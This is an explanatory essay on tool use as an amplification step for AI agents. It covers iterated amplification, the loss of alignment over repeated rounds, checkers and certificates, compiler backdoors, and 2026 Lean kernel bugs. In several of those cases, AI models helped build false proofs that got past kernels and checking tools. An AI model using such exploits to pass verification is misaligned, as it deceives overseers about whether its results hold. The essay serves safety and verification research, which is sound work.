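# Checkable and open-world tools as amplification steps for AI agents

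## Amplification, tools and what it means to check an output

An AI agent is a computer program that works on a task by taking actions, observing the results and using them to choose its next action. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a neural network that reads text and produces more text. The model can only write by itself, but tools let it do more. It can use a calculator to get long multiplications right, a search engine to report events that happened after its training ended, and a compiler (the program that turns source code into something a machine can run) to find out whether the code it has just written is well formed.

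Each of these makes the agent more capable than it was alone, but the agent may not stay as trustworthy. Some years ago, AI safety researchers studied whether an agent stays trustworthy when it is helped by copies of itself instead.

### Iterated amplification

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from the problem that training a machine-learning system requires a way to evaluate how well it is doing, which is hard to find for some goals. For some goals, a short algorithm is enough. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (OpenAI, 2018), a plainer account of the same work, gives the examples of scoring a game of Go and checking whether a set of numbers is in order. For other goals, a person can judge the result. But nobody can reliably judge the design of a city's transit system or every detail of the security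 of a large computer network.

In their proposal, a human expert H takes a question that is too hard for either H or the current agent X to answer alone. H breaks it into subquestions, gives each to a copy of X, and combines the answers into an answer to the original question. Amplifyᴴ(X) denotes this whole arrangement. X is then trained, by ordinary supervised learning, to predict what the arrangement would answer. Other writers call this step distillation, because it trains one fast model to reproduce the work of a slower group. The improved X replaces the old one and the cycle repeats. At the start, X answers at random and is no help to H, so it can learn only the easy answers that H gives unaided. Once X has learned those, H can use it to answer slightly harder questions, X learns those answers too, and the questions it can answer become progressively harder.

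The experiments were modest. One gave the agent a permutation, a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 items, and asked where an item ends up after many reshuffles. H supplied the rule that 2k reshuffles are k reshuffles followed by k more, or σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). A hand-written program stood in for H. X learned this and four similar tasks almost as fast as a network trained directly on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the H program per task, while direct training took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can break up messy real-world problems in the same way.

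In each task, H could also ask "primitive questions", such as where a single reshuffle sends x. H received the correct answer immediately, without the involvement of any copy of X. This was effectively a lookup tool, and it could not be wrong because the experimenters had built it that way.

### The compounding objection

The scheme has to keep the AI aligned as well as make it more capable. An agent is aligned, roughly, if it is trying to do what its operators want. *Iterated Amplification*, a reference page on an online AI safety forum, describes the method as using each AI to build another that is slightly smarter "and still aligned". In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong (2018) lists the claim that amplification "robustly preserves alignment" as one of the key assumptions, and notes that distillation may introduce small errors of its own.

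An error that does no harm once may matter when amplification is repeated. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), written by another researcher and endorsed by Christiano as a reasonable account of his programme, grants that a mostly aligned agent may be tolerable after one round, then raises the question of what happens after a hundred. Suppose, for illustration, that each round had a 0.99 probability of keeping the agent's aims intact, independently of the other rounds. The chance that the aims survived all hundred would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Christiano and colleagues measured a similar effect on accuracy rather than aims. On the permutation task, the amplified system did slightly worse at each depth than X alone did one level down, because one right answer at the top needs several right answers from below.

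Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the objection further in 2018, arguing that a whole does not inherit alignment from its parts. In his example, a crowd of decent people each carry out one step of a computation that none of them understands. Together they may be running a program whose aims would horrify them, and their good intentions don't prevent this because they can't see what the program does. He also worried that if the trained agent imitates the amplified one imperfectly, the next round imitates an imitation. He asked how fast the guarantee of alignment would weaken as the copies got worse, and expected it to weaken quickly for some kinds of imperfection.

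Christiano agreed with much of this as a list of difficulties but rejected the idea that alignment is gradually lost. He argues that misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, so if neither the starting agents nor the way they are combined introduces such pressures, an inexact copy will be clumsier but not hostile. The FAQ describes the safeguards meant to ensure this. The new agent learns only partly by imitation. It also faces random audits, in which the amplified system, which is stronger than the new agent, examines the agent's reasoning and punishes anything subversive. The property to preserve is "corrigibility", roughly a standing caution about whether one is really being helpful. Christiano expects corrigibility to reinforce itself, since an agent with enough of it will want more.

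If he is right, the toy calculation is the wrong model, because each round repairs some of the damage from the round before. He had an argument for hoping this would happen, but no one had shown it working. The same FAQ calls whether amplification preserves alignment an open question. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and he listed errors that are "amplified by amplification" among the possible problems. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a related objection about AI agents that do alignment research. It argues that hard-to-supervise work will contain systematic errors that nobody detects, and that people could combine even correct pieces wrongly, even if no agent intends sabotage.

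Yudkowsky accepted that repetition does no such harm in one case, AlphaGo, the DeepMind Go program that Christiano had offered as a model of amplification. AlphaGo searches ahead with its current network, then trains the network on what the search found. Yudkowsky argued that this process stays on course because the formal rules of Go determine who won at the end of the search, however much the network drifts. Without that external check, the system could judge its play only by its own evaluations.

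### Why a tool is an amplification step

The help in amplification can come from tools as well as copies. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines the "amplification operator" as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model, and Christiano's early account also let the human use any other tools at hand. The structure is the same when an agent answers a question with access to a calculator. So an *amplification step* can be any addition, whether copies, time or tools, that makes an agent more capable than it was alone. The step is *safe* if it preserves the agent's aims and reliability.

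Tools differ in one way from the helpers in Christiano's scheme. Those helpers are copies of an agent already judged to be aligned, and the argument from each round to the next depends on that. A calculator has no aims, and the pages a search engine returns come from strangers with aims of their own. Relying on a tool therefore needs a justification other than its similarity to the agent.

Mechanically, a tool call is an exchange of text. In the simplest pattern described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. A controller outside the model parses the request and routes it to the tool, and the tool's output is added to the text that the model reads next. In one of the paper's worked examples, a user asks whether 97 is prime, and the model requests a function called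 is_prime with the input 97. The function tries to divide 97 by every whole number from 2 to 9 (there is no need to go past the square root), finds no divisor and returns "True". The model reads this output and answers yes.

The same textbook mentions running a snippet of code and searching the internet together, as ways of grounding an agent's reasoning in facts. The model receives both results as text in the same place, but they differ in what anyone could do to check whether that text is right.

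### Recomputing, certifying, believing

Finding the factors of 8,051 takes a search. Someone who tries the primes in order fails with the first 22 and succeeds with the twenty-third, which is 83. (Someone else might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which immediately gives the factors 83 and 97.) Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051, whether the factors came from a calculator, a stranger's web page or a guess. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, nobody knows a fast way to find the factors on an ordinary computer, but multiplying them to check still takes a fraction of a second.

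When an agent uses a search tool to find out who runs a company today, it cannot check the returned name by calculation. Searching again may return the same page. The agent can also consult the company's website, an official register and a newspaper, but these too are only statements that somebody has made, and all three may rely on one press release. A digital signature can establish a document's *provenance*, meaning where it came from and whether anyone altered it on the way, but not whether it is true. The sources may also be out of date if the board has changed the company's leadership since they were published.

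Someone can accept a result because they recomputed it, because they checked a certificate that came with it, or because they believe the source.

Recomputing is the most obvious way to check an output and often the least satisfactory. It takes as much work as the original computation, and a second run of a faulty program will usually repeat the fault. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989), by Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan, proposes a better method. A second program, the *checker*, judges the first program's answer on the input at hand, which is a smaller task than proving the program correct for every input. The checker may use randomness, and it may run the first program on other inputs to see whether its answers are consistent. With high probability, it must accept if the program is correct on all inputs and report a bug if the answer on this input is wrong. The user can push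 the chance of a mistake below 1 in 2ᵏ by choosing a larger k, which requires more computation. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to run substantially faster than the program, not counting the time the program takes when the checker calls it. This rules out a checker that solves the problem again, perhaps with the same bug.

In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a fast way to check matrix multiplication. Suppose a program returns C as the product of two n × n matrices, A and B. Recomputing the product by the schoolbook method takes about n³ steps. Freivalds' check instead draws a random list r of n zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes about n² steps. The two always agree if C is right and disagree at least half the time if C is wrong, so twenty independent draws all miss an error with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, which is less than one in a million. This bound holds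 even if someone chose the errors to get past the check, as long as they could not predict r.

*Certifying Algorithms* (2011), by Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer, gives a general treatment of programs that return a certificate with each answer, which is evidence that a simple checker can use to confirm the answer is right for that input. A standard example is deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. As well as answering yes or no, a certifying program supports a yes with an actual colouring, which anyone can check link by link, and a no with a closed loop that has an odd number of links, which cannot be coloured this way. The user doesn't have to understand the program or trust whoever wrote it, because if a bug produces a wrong answer, no valid certificate for that answer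 exists.

The prime-testing function can be viewed the same way. Given 8,051, it would return only "False", and the agent would have to either recompute the answer or trust it. If it returned "False, because 83 divides it", the factor would serve as a certificate that the agent could check with one division.

A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong result. (Freivalds' check is not strictly sound, but its chance of accepting a wrong result can be made as small as one likes.) Even a sound check is reliable only if everything it depends on works correctly. To check that 83 × 97 = 8,051, one depends on the multiplication routine, the processor, the channel that delivered the two numbers, and the code that reads the verdict. Together, these make up the check's *trusted base*, and much of the appeal of certificates is that they keep this base small.

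The check also compares the result with a *specification*, a statement of what the result must satisfy, which somebody has to write. If the specification requires only two whole numbers whose product is 8,051, "1 × 8,051" passes. The same problem arises in OpenAI's example of sorted numbers, where a program that ignores its input and always returns 1, 2, 3 would pass a check for order alone. A proper specification must also require the output to contain exactly the numbers in the input.

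A tool is *checkable* if some procedure can confirm its result without trusting whoever produced it. It is *open-world* if its result depends on outside parties or on facts that the agent cannot confirm by computation. These labels describe individual results better than whole tools. For example, if a web search for the factors of 8051 finds "83 × 97" on an anonymous page, the agent can check that result by multiplying, whatever else is on the page.

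### The claim under test

The work discussed above suggests the conjecture that only checkable tools are safe amplification steps, though none of it argues for this. The reasoning is that repeated amplification is dangerous because small failures pass unnoticed from one round to the next. A sound check stops them at every round, much as the rules of Go do, but no such check exists for most of what the web supplies. If this is right, an agent can safely take on calculators and compilers, while search engines put it at risk. The conjecture could be wrong because a checkable tool might turn out to harm the agent, or because people might find a way to use an open-world tool safely.

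A checkable tool can let a wrong result through if its checker is unsound, its trusted base has a fault or its specification has a gap. For an open-world tool, the risk depends on how often its sources are mistaken and whether anyone gains by making them wrong.

A tool result's *influence* is the change it makes in what the agent does next, whether or not the result is correct. The prime-testing function returns one of two words, so the influence of any single call is narrow. A web page can contain any text, including text that reads like an order. Eric Langlois discussed this kind of exposure in a winning entry to the competition announced in *Prize for probable problems*. He argued that limiting each agent in an amplified system to a small piece of the input might protect the individual agents but still leave the whole system open to attack, because a suitable input could make the system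 carry out an arbitrary computation.

The two questions can have different answers even when the check is perfect. Yudkowsky's example was a program for solving a Rubik's Cube. Anyone can run it and confirm that it solves cubes, but that test would not reveal that the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send out radio signals.

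## Calculators, interpreters and compilers

A language model produces digits the same way it produces words, by predicting what is likely to come next, and it often gets long multiplications wrong. The simplest remedy is to have the model write out the expression and let a calculator evaluate it.

### Handing over the arithmetic

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) gave a model with 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) a calculator, a search engine and three other tools. The calculator could add, subtract, multiply and divide, and it rounded its results to two decimal places. The model first inserted possible tool calls into ordinary web text. The researchers ran these calls and kept only those whose results made the next words of the text easier to predict. They then trained the model on the text with the remaining calls in it.

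On three collections of school-level word problems, the trained model called the calculator for 97.9% of the questions. On one of them, ASDiv, it solved 40.4% with tool calls enabled and 14.8% with them disabled. GPT-3, a model about 25 times larger, solved 14.0% without tools. (Even the 14.8% was about double the original model's score, which the researchers put down to arithmetic learned from the example calls.)

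One of the candidate calls came from a medical text, which reported that 85 patients (23%) had reached a hospital ward alive. The model generated the call 85 / 23, and the calculator returned 3.70. The division is correct but meaningless here, because 23 was a percentage. Dividing 85 by 0.23 would have given the total number of patients, about 370. The result made the text that followed slightly harder to predict, so the filter would have removed this call from the training data. But the filter cannot run when the trained model answers a new question, because the text after the call does not exist yet.

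A few months earlier, in *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had let the model write a whole program. They showed Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, a few word problems with short Python programs as solutions. In one problem, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores these three numbers under descriptive names, multiplies five by 3 and subtracts the result from 23. A Python interpreter, which runs code directly, then produces the answer.

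On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, Codex solved 65.6% when it reasoned in prose and did its own arithmetic, and 72.0% with the interpreter. It solved only 23.2% when it wrote the program and also had to predict the output, so writing code did not by itself produce the gain. The researchers also replaced one number in each question with a random one of up to seven digits. Codex then solved little more than 20% of the questions by reasoning in prose, but still solved about 61% with the interpreter.

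### The right answer to the wrong sum

Gao and colleagues call the interpreter "correct by construction, given the right program". Python does arithmetic such as 23 − 15 correctly, so errors in the programs must account for almost all of the 28% of GSM8K questions that their method still missed.

Suppose a van drives 60 km to a depot at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. A model asked for the van's average speed might write (30 + 60) / 2, and the calculator would return 45. The correct answer is 40 km/h, because the van covers 120 km in three hours. Repeating the calculation, even on another machine, would not reveal the error because the result would still be 45.

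*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) formalizes this kind of arrangement. The model turns a question q into a formal problem φ, a solver D returns a verdict v with a certificate, a checker accepts or rejects the verdict, and the model turns the verdict into an answer. If the checker is sound, acceptance guarantees that v = D(φ), meaning that the verdict is correct for the problem as the model wrote it, whether or not φ correctly represents q. In the van example, φ is (30 + 60) / 2 and v is 45, so the checker accepts the verdict.

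How often models set up the wrong problem depends heavily on the model and the task. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) tested a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, on turning word problems into programs. On problems with two operations, 98.3% of the programs ran and 86.5% gave the right answer. With six operations, 91.5% still ran, but only 19.5% were right. If errors in each operation were independent, accuracy on six operations would have been about 65%, so the extra steps alone don't explain the drop. Larger models do better, but they also make this kind of error. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025), 36.0% of the wrong responses came from code that ran without error but had faulty logic.

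The gap can be much wider in optimisation, where a model might have to express a delivery schedule as a quantity to minimise and a list of constraints, which a solver then handles. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, cites a result for DeepSeek-V3.2 on problems built from several parts. The solver found a feasible solution for 91.1% of the model's formulations, but only 0.5% of the formulations were correct. The usual repair is to send the solver's error messages back to the model, but a wrong formulation that still runs produces none. The survey estimates that this repair addresses only the 21–31% of failures that are pure coding errors.

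The survey also describes ReLoop, which looks for missing constraints by changing a number in a constraint and solving again. If the optimum doesn't change, the constraint may be missing from the program. ReLoop raised Claude Opus's share of correct formulations from 22.6% to 31.1%, so it is useful but far from a sound check.

Tools still help on balance. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, tested seven models with and without a code interpreter on 1,000 competition mathematics problems, chosen so that code would help but not suffice. Average accuracy rose from 37.8% to 43.3%. OpenAI's o4-mini gained most, going from 45.1% to 64.4%, while GPT-5 went from 67.5% to 71.9% and GPT-4.1-mini slipped from 30.0% to 28.7%. The researchers then looked at the reasoning in solutions that had reached the right answer. With the interpreter, arithmetic errors became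 rarer, but faulty logic and unjustified assumptions became more common in nearly every model. (GPT-5 did the grading, so these categories are less certain than the scores.)

*Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?* (Kodathala and Vunnam, 2026) reports a larger gain. Six models either answered 100 engineering problems directly or wrote an equation for a numerical solver, and using the solver cut the average relative error from 100% to about 26%. However, the solver stopped as soon as it came within 0.0001 of the known correct answer, which a real user would not have. Even with this help, large errors remained when a model wrote the wrong equation.

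### Why people trust the evaluation

We can be far more confident in the evaluation itself. People constantly run the same arithmetic routines and popular compilers on many kinds of input, so someone will soon report a fault that shows up often. A second implementation by different people is a better test for rare faults than heavy use, because it is less likely to contain the same mistake.

Freivalds' check of a matrix product needs no second implementation, and for 2 × 2 matrices it is small enough to work by hand. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a faulty program returns a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), so that only the last entry is wrong. There are four possible draws of the random list r:

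| r | Br | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | agree |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | agree |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | differ |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | differ |

Two of the four draws expose the error. Someone trying to get a wrong matrix past the check might return (44, 49) as the bottom row so that the errors cancel. Then (1, 1) misses the error but (1, 0) catches it, and the chance of detecting the error is again one half.

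Whatever the errors in C, a random draw of r misses them with probability at most 1/2. Let D = C − AB, and suppose that D has a non-zero entry d in row i and column j. Entry i of Dr equals d·rⱼ + s, where s depends only on the other entries of r. For any s, this sum is zero for at most one of the two possible values of rⱼ, which gives the bound of 1/2. The probability that k independent draws all miss the errors is therefore at most 2⁻ᵏ. The check saves no work for 2 × 2 matrices, but for matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, twenty draws take about 6 billion steps, compared with about a trillion for schoolbook multiplication.

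### When the machine is wrong

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, was computing sums over pairs of prime numbers and found inconsistencies after he added a computer with Intel's new Pentium processor. He eventually traced them to the chip's division circuit, and Intel attributed the fault to five missing entries in a lookup table. Most divisions were unaffected, but for 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 the Pentium returned about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382.

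Multiplying the Pentium's answer to 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 by 3,145,727 gives a number 256 short of 4,195,835, far more than rounding could explain. The chip multiplied correctly, so a program running on it could have caught the error this way. Manuel Blum had worked on program checkers five years before the bug, and in *Reflections on the Pentium Division Bug* (1996) he and Hal Wasserman proposed building such checks into computers.

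Intel estimated that one random division in 9 billion would come out wrong. The flaw cost the company $475 million in replacements and write-offs, but its error rate was far lower than the share of word problems that models set up wrongly. It was also a *noisy error*, one that does not depend on who is using the machine or how they check its results.

Compilers are much more complicated than division circuits, and they have more bugs. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. Csmith generates only programs to which the C standard gives a single meaning, so if the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler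 they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced incorrect code for others.

They never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, which is good evidence that independent implementations catch each other's mistakes. But in a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people or teams write programs separately from one specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

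CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed at the French institute Inria, instead comes with a machine-checked proof. The proof shows that any code the compiler produces behaves as the source program prescribes, provided that the C standard defines that program's behaviour. Yang and colleagues found a few early faults in parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover. After the developers fixed these, further testing found no wrong code in about six years of processor time. The trusted base is smaller than an ordinary compiler's, but it still includes the program that checked the proof, the formal descriptions of C and of the processor, and the tools that turn CompCert's output into a finished executable.

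None of this was designed for an *adversarial error*, one that somebody chooses to get past the checks. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described such an error in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). His altered compiler added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. When it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted both alterations into that version. Thompson could therefore delete the alterations from the source code, and each new compiler would still contain them. Each compiler builds the next, much as each agent in Christiano's scheme trains its successor.

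Random testing would almost certainly miss this, because a random program hardly ever resembles the login program. CompCert's proof does not rule it out either, because the proof covers only CompCert's source code, which another compiler has to turn into an executable.

David A. Wheeler's reply, in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), uses a second compiler from an unrelated source. Suppose the owner of compiler A has its source code but suspects that the executable does not match it. The owner compiles A's source with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile A's source again. The first result will usually differ from A's executable, since two compilers rarely produce identical machine code, but it should behave in the same way. The second result should therefore match, bit for bit, the executable that A produces from its own source. If it does,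 nothing has been added to A's executable that is not in its source. The test assumes that compilation always gives the same output for the same input, and that the second compiler does not hide the same alteration. It cannot detect a backdoor in the source code, so somebody still has to read that code.

### What a successful compilation establishes

When a compiler accepts a program, the agent learns that the program follows the language's grammar and any other rules the compiler enforces, such as a rule against adding a number to a list. With CompCert, the agent also learns that the executable will behave as the source code specifies. The program may still crash or run forever, and running it may change files or contact other machines.

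The compiler also does not check whether the program does what its user wanted. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives the example of a storage program whose specification omits the requirement to store the values clients send. If the benchmark uses predictable values, a program that reproduces them without storing anything could pass and then fail with real data. A machine-checked proof would not help, because it would only show that the program meets the same incomplete specification.

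A programmer can give the compiler more to check by stating more of their intent in the program. F#, for example, lets programmers attach units to numbers, and its compiler rejects an attempt to add 60 km to 30 km/h. But it would accept (30 + 60) / 2 for the van, since the average of two speeds is a speed.

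## Lean and the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A program's types can express much more than units such as km/h. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013 (Broekhoff, 2025). Its types are detailed enough to state a whole theorem. In Lean, a mathematical statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a program of that type. For example, a proof of "if A and B, then B and A" is a program that takes a pair, a proof of A and a proof of B, and returns the two in the opposite order. Lean checks the proof by confirming that the program has the type claimed for it, much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't add a number to a list.

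### From script to kernel

People and models usually write a script of short commands called tactics instead of writing such programs directly. A tactic might tell Lean to argue by induction or to simplify an equation. Lean's front end, which is large and complicated, runs the script and builds the complete program, the *proof term*, with every step spelled out. A much smaller program, the *kernel*, then checks the proof term from scratch, so a bug in a tactic should at worst cause a proof to be rejected. The proof term is a certificate of the kind McConnell and colleagues described, and the kernel is its checker.

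This arrangement suits AI models, which can make thousands of attempts but judge them poorly. One accepted proof is enough, however many attempts failed before it. A presentation on Lean's website (June 2026) quotes an award citation that calls Lean the "de facto choice" for AI systems that do mathematics.

A Lean file can also contain *metaprograms*, which run while Lean is still processing the file. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), a post by two formal-methods practitioners who sign as Max and Thomas, explains that a metaprogram can read and write files on the user's machine. It can also redefine Lean's syntax so that the word "theorem" does something else, or pass a definition directly to the kernel, skipping the front end's checks.

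People usually demonstrate a fault in the kernel by proving False, a statement that should have no proof. In Lean's logic, anything follows from False, so anyone who gets the kernel to accept such a proof can prove every statement and its negation.

### Kumar's disproof

The Collatz conjecture is about a simple rule. Take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even, triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Nobody has proved it or found an exception.

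On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. It had no gaps, and the kernel accepted it. According to Max, Kumar had found a bug in the kernel and was using it, cheekily, to help launch his company, which uses Candle, a formally verified proof checker he co-wrote. He was not really claiming to have settled the conjecture. Max adds that anyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat.

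*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), on de Moura's website, describes how Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it on 28 July. The developers pushed a fix one hour later and released it in Lean 4.32.2.

The fault was in how the kernel handled *nested inductive types*. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its values. A natural number, for instance, is either zero or one more than another natural number. The definition is nested if the new type appears inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. For such a definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, which in this case stands in for "list of trees".

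Some types also take an argument that doesn't appear in any of their contents. The kernel dropped these "phantom" arguments when it generated the auxiliary type, and never checked them. Kumar's proof used a malformed expression as a phantom argument and derived a contradiction from it. The front end does check these arguments, so this worked only when a metaprogram sent the definition directly to the kernel. The postmortem describes the bug as one in the implementation, not in the theory behind Lean.

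### Why comparator and nanoda let it through

Lean's developers already had a tool, comparator, for checking proofs from people they don't trust. The user supplies a trusted file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. Comparator processes the untrusted solution in a sandbox, which limits its access to the rest of the machine, and writes out the resulting definitions and proof terms as plain text. It then reads the text back, compares the theorem with the trusted version and has the kernel check the proof. The text cannot run, so the solution's metaprograms can no longer interfere.

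An example from January 2026 shows what this achieves. In the discussion thread *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (2026), James Hanson posted a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which a metaprogram planted a corrupted number in Lean's memory. The kernel's fast arithmetic gave contradictory answers about this number. Two other checking tools, lean4checker and SafeVerify, accepted the proof, but comparator did not. Writing the corrupted number out as text turned it into an ordinary number, and the contradiction disappeared. (SafeVerify's developer posted a fix within six hours.)

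Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, said in the same thread that the tool was meant to be impossible to trick without a bug in the kernel. Kumar's exploit used such a bug. His malformed definition could be written out as text like any other, so the export kept it, and comparator then ran the same faulty kernel on it. Lean's release notes for version 4.32.2 (2026) confirm that the exploit worked even through comparator.

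The remaining safeguard was a second kernel, nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust. It inspected the arguments that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated fault. When an expression picked one field out of a structure, nanoda did not confirm that the expression named the right structure. Kumar's proof placed an expression that named the wrong structure in one of the skipped arguments, and nanoda did not detect the error.

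Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda fault, and a fix had come out a week before Gopinathan's report, so only users with an older copy were exposed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to the official kernel, suggested that the timing was instead due to the recent release of models strong enough to find this sort of bug.

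A third checker would not have helped. *Lean4Lean* (2026) presents a complete kernel written in Lean, which runs 20–50% slower than the official one and can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Its code for inductive types was translated from the official kernel's and had the same fault. In mid-July, all three kernels might have accepted the same false theorem.

### The other faults of 2026

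There were other kernel faults that summer, both before and after Kumar's. On 22 July, Lean 4.32.1 (2026) fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), released on 10 August, list five soundness bugs, including Hulin's and Kumar's, and a possible sixth. Two of the five could get past comparator when it relied on the official kernel alone.

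Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, which he found using the company's internal models. The fixes shipped in Lean 4.33.1 (2026) on 21 August, and the notes for Lean 4.34.0 (2026), released on 14 September, highlight his findings.

The oddest of the three involved the kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal by definition. The test never accepts unequal expressions, but it can miss an equality that holds. To save time, the kernel also stored the equalities it had found and chained them together, so if it had found that a equals b and b equals c, it would accept that a equals c. That inference is valid, but it meant that the same two expressions could fail the test and later pass it, depending on which other comparisons the kernel had made in between. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to construct two different proofs of False.

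In another case, when the kernel could not determine whether something was a proposition, it treated it as a non-proposition instead of rejecting the input. A proof could use this to avoid a restriction on extracting data from propositions. The last of Selsam's faults was in the runtime, the code that manages memory for Lean programs. A 32-bit counter could overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, and an attacker could use the resulting corruption to make the kernel accept a proof of False.

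| Fault | First fixed in | What happened with other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared variable inside a definition (Hulin) | 4.32.1 | comparator not affected |
| Unchecked phantom argument (Kumar) | 4.32.2 | comparator passed it; an older nanoda also accepted the proof, through a fault of its own |
| Equality answers that depended on earlier questions (Selsam) | 4.33.1 | nanoda caught both exploits |
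| Wrong answer about what is a proposition (Selsam) | 4.33.1 | nanoda accepted the false proof too; developers believe lean4lean would not |
| Counter overflow in the runtime (Selsam) | 4.33.1 | kernels not built on Lean's runtime not affected |

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a blog post about the Collatz case, points out that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

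The trusted base also extends beyond the kernel and its runtime. Lean uses an outside library, GMP, for arithmetic on very large numbers. Lean 4.33.1 began to require a newer release of GMP because bugs in older ones could, in rare cases, make Lean accept wrong results. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in the function that extracts substrings. This bug was enough to make Lean 4.33.1 display a nonsensical proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as correct, although the firm stresses that the kernel was not at fault. Its researchers found the problem while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer.

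Nobody was likely to hit any of the kernel faults in the table by accident. According to the 4.34.0 notes, Selsam's three need deliberately constructed input and don't matter to people who check only their own work. The Pentium bug, by contrast, affected anyone who happened to divide the wrong pair of numbers. The kernel faults are closer to Thompson's altered compiler, since they matter when the person or model producing the proof is looking for a way past the check.

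### Independent kernels and fast repair

In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), a security advisory, Jonathan Brossard quotes de Moura as saying "This is going to keep happening", because AIs are so good at exploiting such bugs. According to the postmortem, checking with an independent kernel still works. Kumar's proof needed two distinct bugs in two implementations, and a user with current versions of both kernels would have been safe. The developers repaired the official kernel within an hour of hearing about the fault.

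Against accidental errors, a second kernel should work about as well as a second compiler did in Yang and colleagues' tests. But an adversary can look for one fault in each kernel and then write a single proof that uses both. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of finding a usable fault in each kernel. If the two searches were independent, the chance of finding both faults would be one in a hundred. But the same model can search both kernels, so a stronger model raises both chances together. If each chance rose to one in two, the same calculation would give the attacker a one-in-four chance of success.

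Using a second kernel as a defence assumes that the two kernels have different faults. The proposition fault that Selsam reported is worse for this defence than the Collatz case, because nanoda accepted the same false proof as the official kernel, so the attacker didn't need to find a second fault. Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately can share faults. A second kernel makes an attack harder, but nobody can say by how much, and that may change with each new model.

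The bug was fixed impressively fast, an hour after Gopinathan reported it, but that report came three days after Kumar had published. Kumar had also used the bug on one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, so his proof was bound to attract attention. Someone who wanted to profit from a false proof would choose a dull lemma in the middle of a long project, where fewer people would look. A fix also protects only those who install it, as users of a week-old version of nanoda found.

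Still, a corrected kernel can recheck every old proof and find the false ones, because the proof term is a permanent record. Most other mistakes can't be traced this way after a repair. The developers have also added checks that don't depend on knowing the next bug in advance. In version 4.33.1, the kernel verifies rules that it generates for inductive types and used to accept without checking. Breitner has written a separate tool that rebuilds inductive types from simpler parts, and it caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits of the equality fault.

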